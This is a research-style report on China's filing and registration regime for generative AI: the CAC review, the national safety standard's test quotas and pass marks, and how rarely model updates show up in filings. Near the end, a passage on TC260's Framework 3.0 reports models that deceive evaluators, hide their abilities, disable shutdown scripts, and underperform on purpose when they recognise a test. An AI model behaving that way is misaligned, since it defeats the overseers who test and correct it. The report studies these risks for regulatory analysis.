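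A chatbot may also be hard to trace through both records because the names differ. Alibaba's notice calls Qwen's algorithm the "DAMO Academy interactive multi-capability synthesis algorithm", after the company's research institute. The two filed models behind the same product are the "Tongyi Qianwen large model" and "Tongyi Wanxiang", and different companies filed them. The notice lists all three names on one page, so readers can see that they belong together.

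### The duty to display a filing number

Article 26 of the recommendation provisions requires a provider that has completed an algorithm filing to show its filing number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. The deep synthesis provisions impose the same duty on service providers and technology supporters. For generative AI, the CAC's notice requires applications and functions already online to identify the filed or registered service they use by showing the model's name and its filing or online number, either prominently or on the product's details page. The Guangzhou guide says only that companies "may" (可) display the number, so following the national notice is safer.

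Wang and Yang found in 2024 that the app stores of Huawei, OPPO, Tencent, vivo and Xiaomi all required a completed algorithm filing before listing an app with deep synthesis or generative AI. A company that never files risks losing most of its distribution on Android phones in China. But a filing number looks the same whether the filing is current or outdated, so a store would need other information to notice that the model had changed.

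The displayed model name, "Tongyi Qianwen large model", doesn't include a version that could alert users to an update, and it can stay the same across generations. The Qwen app's online number, Shanghai-TongYi-20250512S0081, doesn't appear to include a model version either. It appears to combine the place, the app's name, the registration date of 12 May 2025 and a serial number. It also uses the name Tongyi, although Alibaba's notice now calls the app Qwen. The notice gives no filing numbers for the two models, but the CAC's wording may allow the app's online number instead.

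Some companies date their notices. Moonshot's *Public Notice of Algorithm and Model Filing Information for Kimi* (2026), which covers the filings behind the Kimi chatbot, is dated 20 July 2026. The date helps a reader with an earlier copy notice that Moonshot has revised the text, though the revision could concern a new app or a corrected address rather than a new model. The notice applies to Kimi's website, apps and mini-programs, and also to "innovative forms that emerge with technological development", so Moonshot can add a new type of product without changing that part of the text.

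### Which entries a model update makes out of date

The table shows how a model update affects the accuracy of each item. Whether an inaccurate item obliges the company to make a change filing depends on how one reads "filed information" in Article 24.

| Item | Who can read it | Would a model update make it out of date? |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm filing** | | |
| Provider details | CAC; the public sees the company's name | No |
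| Statement of responsibility for algorithm security | CAC | No, unless the company also changes its staff or procedures |
| Algorithm type | CAC and public | Rarely |
| Training datasets and their sources | CAC | Yes, if the company trains on new datasets |
| Use of biometric or personal information | CAC | Only if the model takes new kinds of input |
| Self-assessment report | CAC | Yes after a replacement, if it describes the old model; perhaps in part after a fine-tune |
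| Product and functions | CAC; the public sees the main uses | Only if the update adds or removes a function |
| Principle, operation, uses and purpose | CAC and public | Seldom, because companies describe them so generally |
| **Generative AI filing** | | |
| Form | CAC; the public sees the listed details | Yes for training data, if it changes; less often for functions |
| Security assessment report | CAC | Yes, because its test results belong to the old model |
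| Service agreement and privacy policy | CAC and users | Only if the terms or the use of personal data change |
| Data annotation rules | CAC | Yes, if people labelled the new data under different rules |
| Blocked keywords | CAC | Yes after a change to the list; no if only the weights change |
| Test questions | CAC | Not necessarily; the company can put the same questions to the new model |
| Interface details | CAC | Only if the company changes the interface |
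| Test accounts, with and without filters | CAC | Yes, if they still lead to the old model |
| Model name, company, place and number | CAC and public | No, unless the name includes a version |

An update mostly affects items that only the CAC can read, such as the datasets and test results. A researcher or competitor who suspects that a company has replaced its model without telling the CAC therefore can't use the public entry to check. The CAC can compare the confidential documents with the live product, but it needs a reason to look, and the company usually knows of that reason before the CAC does.

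### What studies of the registry have found

Sheehan and Du compared the filings with model cards, the short documents in which some developers describe a model's intended use, performance and limitations. Model cards emphasise performance, often across different groups of people, and are written for both experts and the general public. The Chinese filings instead emphasise security, as the government defines it.

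Sheehan and Du also doubted whether the CAC had the expertise to understand what it received. They cited a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees had to explain their algorithms to officials with metaphors and simplified language. But they expected even a minimal record to be useful, because officials could use it to see what information they lacked and to justify demanding more. As they expected, the CAC now asks for more. Its generative AI filing includes keyword lists, test questions and accounts as well as written descriptions, and officials can use these additions without understanding how the model works.

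Later researchers have mostly used the public entries to study the industry. Trivium China collected all the CAC's algorithm registration records in a spreadsheet for *Seeking the next DeepSeek* and used them to examine how fast the sector was growing, where companies were building generative AI tools, which firms and industries were most active, and what part the state and foreign companies played. By April 2025, the spreadsheet contained 3,739 tools from about 2,353 companies and was growing by 250 to 300 entries a month, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*.

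Most of these entries must come from the algorithm registry, because the total is three times the number of generative AI filings that the CAC reported a year and a half later. The 2022 provisions allow companies to file in that registry after launch, so Gradient Flow's description of the entries as public-facing services that had to register before deployment can't be true of all of them.

The spreadsheet lists each tool's name, company, province, function, approval date and registration number, and whether it serves businesses or consumers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* draws on a similar dataset of new public-facing models, organized by developer, purpose, place and date. Such data make it easy to count new entrants but hard to follow a model after its approval. A chatbot may still appear only once after its developer has replaced the model five times, and a company with several small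 algorithms appears several times.

Subsidies may also affect the counts. Wang and Yang cite a 2024 policy in Guangzhou's Haizhu district that offered companies a one-off reward of up to 200,000 yuan for completing an algorithm filing. The reward encourages companies to file but not to keep their filings current.

The CAC provides filing templates with required headings, but Liu considers them superficial and says they require much the same information about every algorithm, whatever its risk. The templates also do not warn companies when an answer might expose personal information or a trade secret. Liu argues that the recommendation provisions do not properly specify what providers should disclose to the public, so providers largely decide for themselves and publish little of use.

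The second criticism needs some qualification. Article 16 requires providers to publish the basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism of their recommendation services, and the registry has fixed headings for this information. But the rules set no standard for the answers, so the Weibo formula and the much more specific description of Alibaba's storage filter both satisfy the same headings.

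Liu recognises that publishing more information could reveal valuable technology, and therefore proposes a list of information that companies may keep secret, disclosure requirements that vary with risk, and a channel for the public to comment on entries and report problems. Liu does not propose adding a version number or a date of last revision to each entry. Either would reveal little secret information, since companies usually advertise their new models anyway.

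## How a generative AI service is reviewed before launch

The provincial cyberspace office reviews a generative AI service before launch, followed by the national CAC. If a submission does not meet the requirements, the company corrects its model or documents and resubmits, so the version that officials accept may differ from the one they first received.

### From first contact to a filing number

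Under the Guangzhou guide, a local company that has built a chatbot on its own model first reports its plan to the provincial office, which gives it the filing form. The company then prepares the documents, assesses the service itself and sets up the test accounts. The national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) has set out basic safety requirements for such services since 1 November 2025.

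Once the company has submitted everything, the provincial office checks the documents and runs a technical test of the model's safety. If the service fails, the office tells the company what to change, and the company revises its documents or adjusts the model before submitting again. If the service passes, the office sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. The CAC issues a filing number if the service passes. Otherwise the company has to start the filing again. The guide does not specify whether the national CAC puts new questions to the model or only studies the provincial results.

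In July 2024, the Financial Times reported that officials were reviewing models from start-ups and large companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Euronews (2024). Local officials tested the models' answers to a range of questions, many of them about politically sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. They also reviewed training data and safety processes, according to NBC Chicago's account of the same report. In an interview quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said a special CAC team had come to the company's office and done the audit in its conference room.

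When Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024, the authorities had not published what the inspectors tested. All the insiders agreed that content security, the control of unlawful and politically unacceptable output, would be central. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced the tests, but Bit Wise could not find out which agencies ran them. Woo (2025) reported in *China is worried AI threatens party rule* that the authorities had formalised their rules in November 2025 and that chatbots had to pass an ideological test before going public.

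Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether companies start the process themselves or wait for a request from the CAC after an ordinary algorithm filing. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices test the models or only forward the documents. Bit Wise suggested that practice might differ between provinces, and found that a company's experience could be out of date three months later. In Guangdong, according to the Guangzhou guide, the company makes the first contact and the provincial office tests the model.

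On 9 November 2026, the CAC opened a single website for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings and closed the older algorithm filing system. It said the new site would standardise the work and make filings easier to submit and look up. The review itself may not have changed much. Eleven days later, the CAC still directed providers of generative AI services to their local offices for both filing and registration.

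### How long the review takes

The guide sets no time limit for any of these steps. The best available figure comes from Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that the average filing time had fallen from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The officials credited a new one-on-one guidance system, which had helped 54 large models through filing and 43 products through registration.

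The figure covers a large part of the market, since Beijing had about 30 percent of the country's filed models in January, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). But Beijing's officials have more practice than those elsewhere, so other provinces may be slower. GMT8 Press does not specify whether the average counts from a company's first contact or from its formal submission. If it counts from submission, some of the time saved may come from companies now making corrections before they submit, with the officials' advice. An average for completed filings would also leave out companies still correcting their models.

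Officials now appear to handle many more cases each month, judging by national totals. Bit Wise reports 190 filed models as of August 2024, about a year after the first approvals, or roughly 16 a month. In September and October 2026 the CAC completed 133 filings, or about 66 a month. The increase could be due to more staff, lighter checks or better-prepared applicants, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

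There is less evidence that the review varies with risk. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering requiring the full process only for a smaller group of high-risk models. The agency had already relaxed its assessments of data exports that spring, partly because it could not keep up with applications. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models, reduce companies' compliance costs and develop safety standards for classification and grading.

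The CAC's November 2026 notice still distinguishes only between filing and application registration. Which one applies depends on whose model a product uses, not how risky the product is. The notice separately counts three services that run on phones and one companion service, but all four completed the ordinary filing.

### Correction instead of refusal

Lawyers told Bit Wise that no company formally fails, and the Guangzhou guide largely confirms this. Even a failure at the national stage leads only to a new filing, and the guide does not limit the number of attempts.

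The review delays a company's launch. The Hangzhou employee said the company's model did not pass the first time, for unclear reasons, and staff asked people at other companies for advice. It passed on the second attempt after months of "guessing and adjusting". The guide, by contrast, describes specific feedback from the provincial office, and Beijing's one-on-one guidance may have reduced the guesswork there. Bit Wise suggested that the wait might lead some companies to launch abroad first or focus on business customers.

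The lack of a formal refusal also gives officials more discretion. They can keep a chatbot off the market by asking for further changes, without issuing a decision that the company could challenge.

Because of these repeated corrections, the accepted model is often the last of several versions. Suppose the Guangzhou company submits its chatbot in March and the provincial office finds too many unacceptable answers. The company fine-tunes the model and submits a second version in April, which does better but still fails on one topic. A third version, with more training and a new filter, passes in May, so the service that receives the filing number is one that officials helped shape.

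The company's documents may describe an earlier version of the model than the one officials approve. Under the guide, a company revises its materials or adjusts its model, but it doesn't have to submit a new security assessment report after each adjustment. A careful official would probably ask for one. Otherwise the file could contain test results for a version from March and an approval of a version from May. Repeated correction also improves the model mainly on the subjects that officials ask about. If they concentrate on political content, a pass is weaker evidence about other risks, such as bad medical advice.

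While a company's filing is under review, officials test each adjusted model before they accept it. If the company makes a similar adjustment after receiving its filing number, the published rules do not clearly require it to show the new version to anyone.

### Registration or licence

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang accepts that Article 17 introduced a licensing requirement and calls China the first and only country to have one for generative AI services, but argues that regulators soon relaxed it. Eleven companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, received approval on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, and more than 40 models and applications had been approved by January 2024. Lawyers interviewed in Hong Kong in December 2023 reported that companies were merely registering their assessments with local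 offices. Zhang sees the relaxation as part of a policy of putting growth ahead of strict regulation.

A company's own model goes through a provincial test and a second review at the national CAC, so the procedure does not fit this description. The early approvals are also weak evidence of a light review, because the draft measures had been public since April 2023 and the eleven companies could have started working with officials months before the final rules took effect.

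Zhang's description is closer to application registration, which local offices handle. The Guangzhou guide does not require a security assessment report for registration. The match is imperfect, since the lawyers spoke of companies that did register their assessments, but they may have seen an early form of this procedure. Registration is now more common than filing. In September and October 2026, 224 applications completed registration and 133 services completed filing. All the registered applications, however, depend on models that had to go through the stricter filing procedure.

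Sheehan writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the Chinese state usually uses filing systems mostly to collect basic information and does not intend them as licences. It keeps such records of construction projects, published books and even the colours of cars. With generative AI, Sheehan argues, filing came close to licensing. Companies and officials first worked out informally which models were safe enough to accept, and in October 2023 a standards body published draft tests for models to pass before filing.

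The Guangzhou procedure supports Sheehan's reading, since a company gets its number only after two sets of officials have accepted the model. The language of local governments supports it too. The Beijing municipal government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) describes a Mercedes-Benz virtual assistant as "approved for operation" after a review by several national authorities.

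Such language is not decisive, because people use the word "licence" loosely. Han Kun reported that a leading app store operator, which Zhang identifies as Apple, removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in China in July 2023. The operator told a developer that its app lacked the necessary licence and mentioned a licence from the industry ministry, which does not run the CAC's filing system.

Bit Wise's interviews are stronger evidence because the lawyers had guided companies through the process. The lawyers were few and anonymous, and they spoke more than two years ago, but the later Guangzhou guide and Woo's reporting agree with their account of official control before launch. Sheehan's reading better describes what happens before a company launches its own public chatbot.

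The Guangzhou guide is less helpful on what happens after the review. It mentions no conditions, expiry date or procedure for approving new versions, though a licence for a product that changes would normally come with at least one of these.

### What officials are legally bound to check

The view that filing amounts to licensing has less support in law than in official practice. China's Administrative Licensing Law does not allow ministries to create new licences in their own rules, which include the Interim Measures. The Interim Measures also borrow their filing provisions, and Article 25 of these lets officials refuse incomplete materials but does not mention models that give unacceptable answers.

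*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索* (2025), an article on generative AI filing published by the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, argues that the law should confirm filing authorities' duties to receive materials and review them procedurally. Authorities would check whether the company has submitted the right documents in the right form, not whether the chatbot's answers are good enough. Liu's view of algorithm filing as record-keeping is consistent with this proposal.

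If that is all a filing involves, officials need another legal basis for testing models, which the security assessment in Article 17 could provide. According to Bit Wise, some lawyers called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0" in the summer of 2023 because the authorities were relying on the 2018 assessment, in which the police also take part. After the final measures came out, the CAC took sole charge and the name fell out of use. The resulting procedure is legally a filing but includes much of the content of a security assessment.

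Officials test a model before launch using one combined procedure, which makes it harder to identify a company's duties after an update. Filing amendments and new security assessments have different triggers, and the law does not explain which trigger would require a company to repeat the combined procedure.

The 2025 article proposes reforms that would make the process more predictable. Officials would have to tell companies clearly what to correct, apply different review standards to different classes of algorithm and set flexible filing periods. The article also recommends a system of notification and commitment (告知承诺制), in which officials explain the conditions, a company promises in writing to meet them, and officials accept the filing based on that promise. This could suit model updates, because a company could release a repaired model quickly and still be held accountable if its promise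 proved false.

### Whether approval covers the next version

If officials are approving the behaviour they tested, a new model needs a new review, because they tested answers that users no longer receive. The repeated tests before launch support this view, since officials who send a chatbot back over a few bad answers presumably care whether a different model is running under the same filing number a month later.

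If approval attaches to the entry for the service, the company can replace the model as long as the entry remains accurate. The way filings are recorded supports this second view. The CAC counts services and applications, not versions, and the Guangzhou guide has no separate procedure for the next version of a filed model. Apple's filing for tablets and laptops also concerned which devices the service covers, and Yicai's headline mentioned no new model.

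The number of services makes a full review of every new model impractical. If each of the 1,245 filed services replaced its model twice a year, officials would have to do about 2,490 more reviews a year, roughly three times the 800 or so first filings they have recently handled annually. At Beijing's average of two months per filing, a service that released a new model every quarter would be under review for two thirds of the year.

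Officials may handle model updates informally. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC and providers stay in contact after a launch, much as regulators do with ordinary online platforms. An official could ask to test a major new model but let a routine fine-tune go ahead, without either decision appearing in the public record. This would avoid thousands of full reviews, but companies would have to ask their local office which updates need one, and offices in different provinces might give different answers.

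## The national safety standard and retesting after updates

The filing rules leave open whether approval of one model covers the next version, but the technical standard behind the review requires a provider to have a procedure for repeating its safety assessment after an "important" update. The provider decides which updates are important, organises the assessment itself and does not have to send the results to the CAC. The main test has a fixed pass mark, so a new model can give many more unsafe answers than the old one and still pass.

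### From a technical document to a national standard

Most of the current tests were already in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), a February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. A company making a generative AI filing had to assess its service against each requirement and submit the report. If the service failed a requirement, the company could show that a different measure had the same effect or explain how it planned to meet the requirement later. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legal part had to sign the report.

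The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), followed and kept the earlier document's title. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) was one of the two bodies that issued it. According to Digital Policy Alert, TC260 opened consultation on a draft on 23 May 2024 and adopted the standard on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The drafting organisations included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and DeepSeek, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so several companies helped write the tests for their own models.

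GB/T identifies a recommended standard, whereas GB alone identifies a mandatory one, according to the company Tech Jacks Solutions. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by missing one of the numbers. Before launch, though, it has little choice but to meet them, because the standard is intended partly to support filing and testing, and officials can send back a chatbot that falls short. The recommended status matters more after launch, when a company can release a new version without waiting for anyone to accept it.

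The national standard moved most of the numbers from the main text to an appendix "for reference". Two important limits remain in the main text: the 90 percent pass mark for a model's output, and a ban on training data from any source with more than 5 percent unlawful or harmful content. The standard also dropped the instruction to submit the assessment report with the filing, although the Guangzhou guide still requires the report. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated both texts. CSET questions in its introduction to the SAMR standard whether the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

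### The required tests

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group has eight political and public-order risks, such as inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and promoting terrorism. The second covers nine kinds of discrimination. The third has five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and the fourth has seven violations of other people's rights, such as invading privacy. The fifth has two risks for medical, financial and other sensitive services: seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers.

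Companies compile their own keywords and write their own questions. The appendix gives these minimum figures:

| Material | Total | Coverage | Update at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 | 200 for each political and public-order risk, 100 for each kind of discrimination | Weekly |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000 | 50 for each risk in those two groups, 20 for each of the others | Monthly |
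| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 20 for each risk in the same two groups | Monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 20 for each of 13 subjects | Monthly |

A company that follows these intervals will change its keyword list within a week and its test questions within a month, so both will soon differ from the copies in its filing. The intervals apply only to updating the lists. The main text also requires routine monitoring and evaluation of the model but sets no interval for it, so a company could revise its questions every month and test the model with them much less often.

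The tests use random samples:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model output, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Model output, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
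| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

An acceptable answer contains none of the 31 risks. The output test applies to the model's raw answers, before any filter changes or blocks them. If a model fails 10 percent of the questions, users should see fewer than one unsafe answer in ten, because filters catch some of them and companies write the test questions to probe for risks. To raise this score, a company has to change the model rather than add blocked keywords.

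A model that refused everything would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, which checks whether it answers questions it should answer. Those questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding all political topics.

Sampling the training data is less useful for updates. Suppose a company fine-tunes its model on a new dataset that makes up one thousandth of all its training texts. A random sample of 4,000 texts would contain about four from the new dataset, so the result would hardly change even if all four were unlawful. The 5 percent limit solves much of this problem, because the company has to check samples from each source separately, before and after it collects the data.

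### The clause on updates and upgrades

Clause 5.4 requires a provider to have a safety management strategy for updates and upgrades in general, and a procedure for "organizing in-house safety assessments again after important model updates and upgrades". TC260 had included both requirements in the 2024 document.

The standard defines seven terms, including "training data" and "service provider", but not "important". Replacing all of a model's weights presumably counts as an important update. A fine-tune on medical conversations is harder to classify, because the company could point to the small amount of new data, while an official could point to the danger of bad medical advice. The rules for models that run on users' own devices refer to "major" (重大) updates and don't define that term either.

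The official Chinese text requires the provider to organise the new assessment itself (自行组织). The provider can probably hire an outside tester, since the 2024 document expressly allowed this for self-organised assessments. The assessment comes "after" the update, which could mean either after the company changes the model but before users receive it, or after the release.

Clause 5.4 does not require the provider to send the results to the CAC, which would receive them only under another rule, such as the 2018 provisions on security assessments, or if officials asked for them during an inspection. An inspector who followed the appendix would look for the strategy, the procedure and an assessment record for each important update. The criteria for this clause don't include the result of the assessment, though the new model still has to meet the pass marks. If a company considered none of its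 updates important, it would have no records to show, and the inspector could find a fault only by disputing that judgment.

Another provision covers more updates but is optional. The standard gives an example of how to make a model safer during training, using a bank of questions that can cause it to produce risky output. The provider uses these questions to improve the model and repeats them after any optimisation, update or upgrade, whether important or not. Repeating them would show whether old faults had returned. The standard does not require the provider to keep these questions separate from those in the formal assessment. If a provider trains its model on the assessment questions, the model's score may rise even though it answers other questions on the same topics as badly as before.

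Users may keep an old model on a phone or other device long after the provider has released a new one. The standard requires the provider to fix security flaws promptly, for example with a patch. When a major update is available, the provider must also repeatedly remind users who have not updated for a long time. The standard does not require it to disable the old model.

### A pass mark and a test for regression

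Suppose an update raises the share of a chatbot's answers to the test questions that are unsafe from 2 percent to 6 percent. If the company tests the new model on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, it can expect about 60 unsafe answers. The standard allows 100, so the model passes. The number typically varies by seven or eight from sample to sample, but a model with this failure rate would exceed 100 less than once in a million tests.

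The table shows how likely a model is to pass at different failure rates, assuming each question has the same independent chance of producing an unsafe answer.

| Unsafe answers | Expected in a sample of 1,000 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 6% | 60 | Almost 100% |
| 8% | 80 | About 99% |
| 10% | 100 | About 53% |
| 12% | 120 | About 3% |

A pass mark shows whether a model meets a fixed minimum, while a regression test compares the new model with the old one to see whether anything has become worse. In this example, the company would see about 20 unsafe answers from the old model and 60 from the new one. If the two were equally safe, chance would produce such a large gap only a few times in a million. The company could therefore be confident that the update had made the model less safe, even though both versions pass.

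The comparison would take little extra preparation because the standard already requires providers to back up their models, so the old version should be available. The company would need to put the same questions to both versions, because it revises its questions every month and an earlier score may come from an easier set. Even then, a sample of 1,000 is too small to detect every decline. If unsafe answers rose from 2 to 3 percent, the old model would produce about 20 failures and the new one about 30, but chance alone produces a gap of ten or more about one time in six.

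A model can also meet the overall pass mark while failing every question about one risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 about promoting terrorism, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. If an update made the model fail all 25, its overall failure rate would rise by only 2.5 percentage points. For a risk with the minimum of 20 questions, such as invading privacy, failing every sampled question would add one point. Separate results for each risk would reveal the problem. Companies already need procedures for recognising all 31 risks, but the standard sets no separate pass marks for them.

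The refusal tests have stricter limits. If an update raised wrongful refusals from 2 to 6 percent, a sample of 300 would contain 18 on average, and the standard allows 15. The model would fail about seven times in ten. The tests are therefore more likely to catch an update that makes a chatbot too cautious than one that triples its unsafe answers.

A fixed pass mark still has advantages, because companies know in advance what they have to achieve and officials can apply it to a first model, which has no earlier version for comparison. A ban on any decline could block a model that gave slightly more inaccurate answers but far fewer that promoted violence. A rule against declines would need its own threshold, such as a closer review whenever unsafe answers rose by half. If the standard added such a rule to the 90 percent mark, a company would have to explain a large decline but would not automatically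 have to withdraw the update.

### Version records in an industry standard

The Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025), an industry standard that took effect on 24 December 2025, is more detailed about changes. It is a group standard (团体标准), which companies adopt voluntarily, and its drafters included Alibaba and the video platform Kuaishou. Despite its title, it covers all five types of algorithm in the 2022 provisions, including those that generate content.

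The standard recommends that companies have a set process for updates. In its example, the development team submits a change request with the reason for the change, its likely effects and an assessment of compliance. A tester then checks the new version, and the company releases it to a small group of users before gradually extending it to others. Companies must also record each version's number, release date, changes and repairs, and manage releases so that they can withdraw a faulty version or return to an earlier one.

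A company can also run a controlled experiment, in which some users receive the new version while others keep the old one. This provides the comparison that the national standard lacks, but it may not cover safety. For recommendation algorithms, the Internet Society of China suggests measuring the range of content, the accuracy of recommendations and user satisfaction. To detect a rise in harmful content, a company would have to measure harmful content too.

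After a "major change" to an algorithm, the company must update its public description within two working days of completing the regulator's filing and any other necessary steps. This deadline implies that companies are expected to report such changes through the filing system, which supports the broader reading of Article 24. But an industry association cannot decide what the CAC's rules mean, and this standard does not define a major change either.

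### Risks outside the tests

The national standard mostly concerns the content of a model's answers. In its introduction to SAMR's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, CSET describes the main aim as preventing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, from pornography and defamation to criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. The final version also sets its highest minimums for test questions on political risks and discrimination.

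In a 2024 document, TC260 advised providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. The document contained no specific tests for these abilities, and the 2025 standard omits the advice. Instructions for making a weapon could still count as endangering national security or as content that other laws prohibit, but companies do not have to include a question about them in their tests. An update that made a model much better at writing malware might therefore leave its score unchanged.

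TC260 has covered such risks in separate guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024. The second edition, in September 2025, refined the risk categories and introduced principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The third followed on 14 September 2026. TC260 prepared it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

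The new edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. It also lists cyberattacks that AI agents start on their own.

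Such behaviour could make retesting misleading. If a new model recognises the test questions and answers them more carefully than it answers ordinary users, it may score higher than the old model even though the service has become less safe.

The framework has no legal force of its own and does not amend the tests in the national standard. In Hangzhou Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls it a yardstick regulators can use when supervising companies.

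Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). If officials ran the same benchmark on each new version, they could compare models without relying on questions the companies wrote.

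In China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged that routine professional testing was urgently needed for safety guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Research described a system that would combine companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The national standard requires only the companies' own assessments for model updates.

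## What the public record shows about updates to filed models

Providers keep the results of their own retests, so outsiders have to look for updates in the CAC's periodic notices of filed services. The notices list hundreds of new filings but almost no changes to existing ones. On 20 November 2026, the CAC reported that the filing information of one generative AI service had changed during September and October, although companies had completed 1,112 filings by the end of August.

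### The CAC's totals

The CAC published these notices about once a quarter in early 2025 and now publishes them roughly every two months. The table combines figures from the notices. The April 2026 totals are the February totals plus the new cases.

| Date | New filings | Filings in total | Registrations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 238 during 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 44 since December | 346 | – |
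| 30 June 2025 | 93 since March | 439 | 233 |
| 1 November 2025 | 172 since June | 611 | 306 |
| 31 December 2025 | 137 since 1 November | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 48 in two months | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 72 in two months | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 120 in two months | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 124 in two months | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 133 in two months | 1,245 | 955 |

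The 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert. The 2025 figures come from Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules* (2025), GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers January and February 2026, and a second entry in the same series covers March and April. TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) reproduce the text of the summer notices.

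Each total is the previous total plus the new filings. For the ten months to October 2026, the sum is:

748 + 48 + 72 + 120 + 124 + 133 = 1,245

The registrations add up in the same way, from 435 at the end of 2025 to 955. The sum excludes the changed filing, so the CAC does not count a change as a new filing. It also does not appear to subtract filings that companies cancel.

The notices use the word 累计, "cumulatively", which suggests that 1,245 is the number of services that have ever completed a filing. Some of the 302 services filed by the end of 2024 have probably closed since then, so the number still running is likely lower, but the totals do not show by how much.

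Beijing's figures follow the same pattern. The city's total rose from 319 filed services on 24 September 2026 to 325 on 28 October, after six additions, according to *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a notice on Beijing Daily's website. Shanghai's office also usually announces additions, such as 16 in July and 17 in September.

### One change in two months

The CAC's notices for May and June 2026 and for July and August mention no changed filings. The available summaries of earlier notices don't mention any either, although a summary could easily omit a sentence about one service. The change reported in November therefore appears to be the first in the series. Either no earlier change qualified, or the CAC had only just begun to report changes. It had opened its new filing website eleven days before the November notice, which may have made changes easier to count.

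One change in two months is very few for a list of 1,112 services. At that rate, the list would have six changes a year, and the average service would amend its filing about once every 185 years. Chance does not explain the low rate. If five changes were usual in two months, a period with one or none would occur only about 4 percent of the time. Even five changes would mean that the average service amended its filing once every 37 years.

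Companies change their names much more often than that, and Article 24 lists the provider's name. The count is therefore too low to include every change that companies must file, even if they never had to report a new model. Either most companies fail to file even the simplest amendments, or the CAC publishes only some of the changes it receives.

### Apple Intelligence

The clearest public example of a change to a filed service is Apple Intelligence, a set of writing, image and assistant functions built into Apple's devices. *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the news portal ifeng, reports that a subsidiary, Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), made the filing. The technology site Kuai Keji reported in *国行iPad/Mac能用上AI了！Apple智能备案新增平板、笔记本* (2026) that the company completed it on 8 July 2026.

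On 15 July the CAC announced Apple's filing together with those of six other services in *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). All seven are on-device services (端侧), which run at least partly on the user's phone instead of only on the company's servers. In its next regular notice, the CAC also counted seven such services for July and August, so it seems no others completed a filing in those months. Three more followed in September and October, for a total of ten since July.

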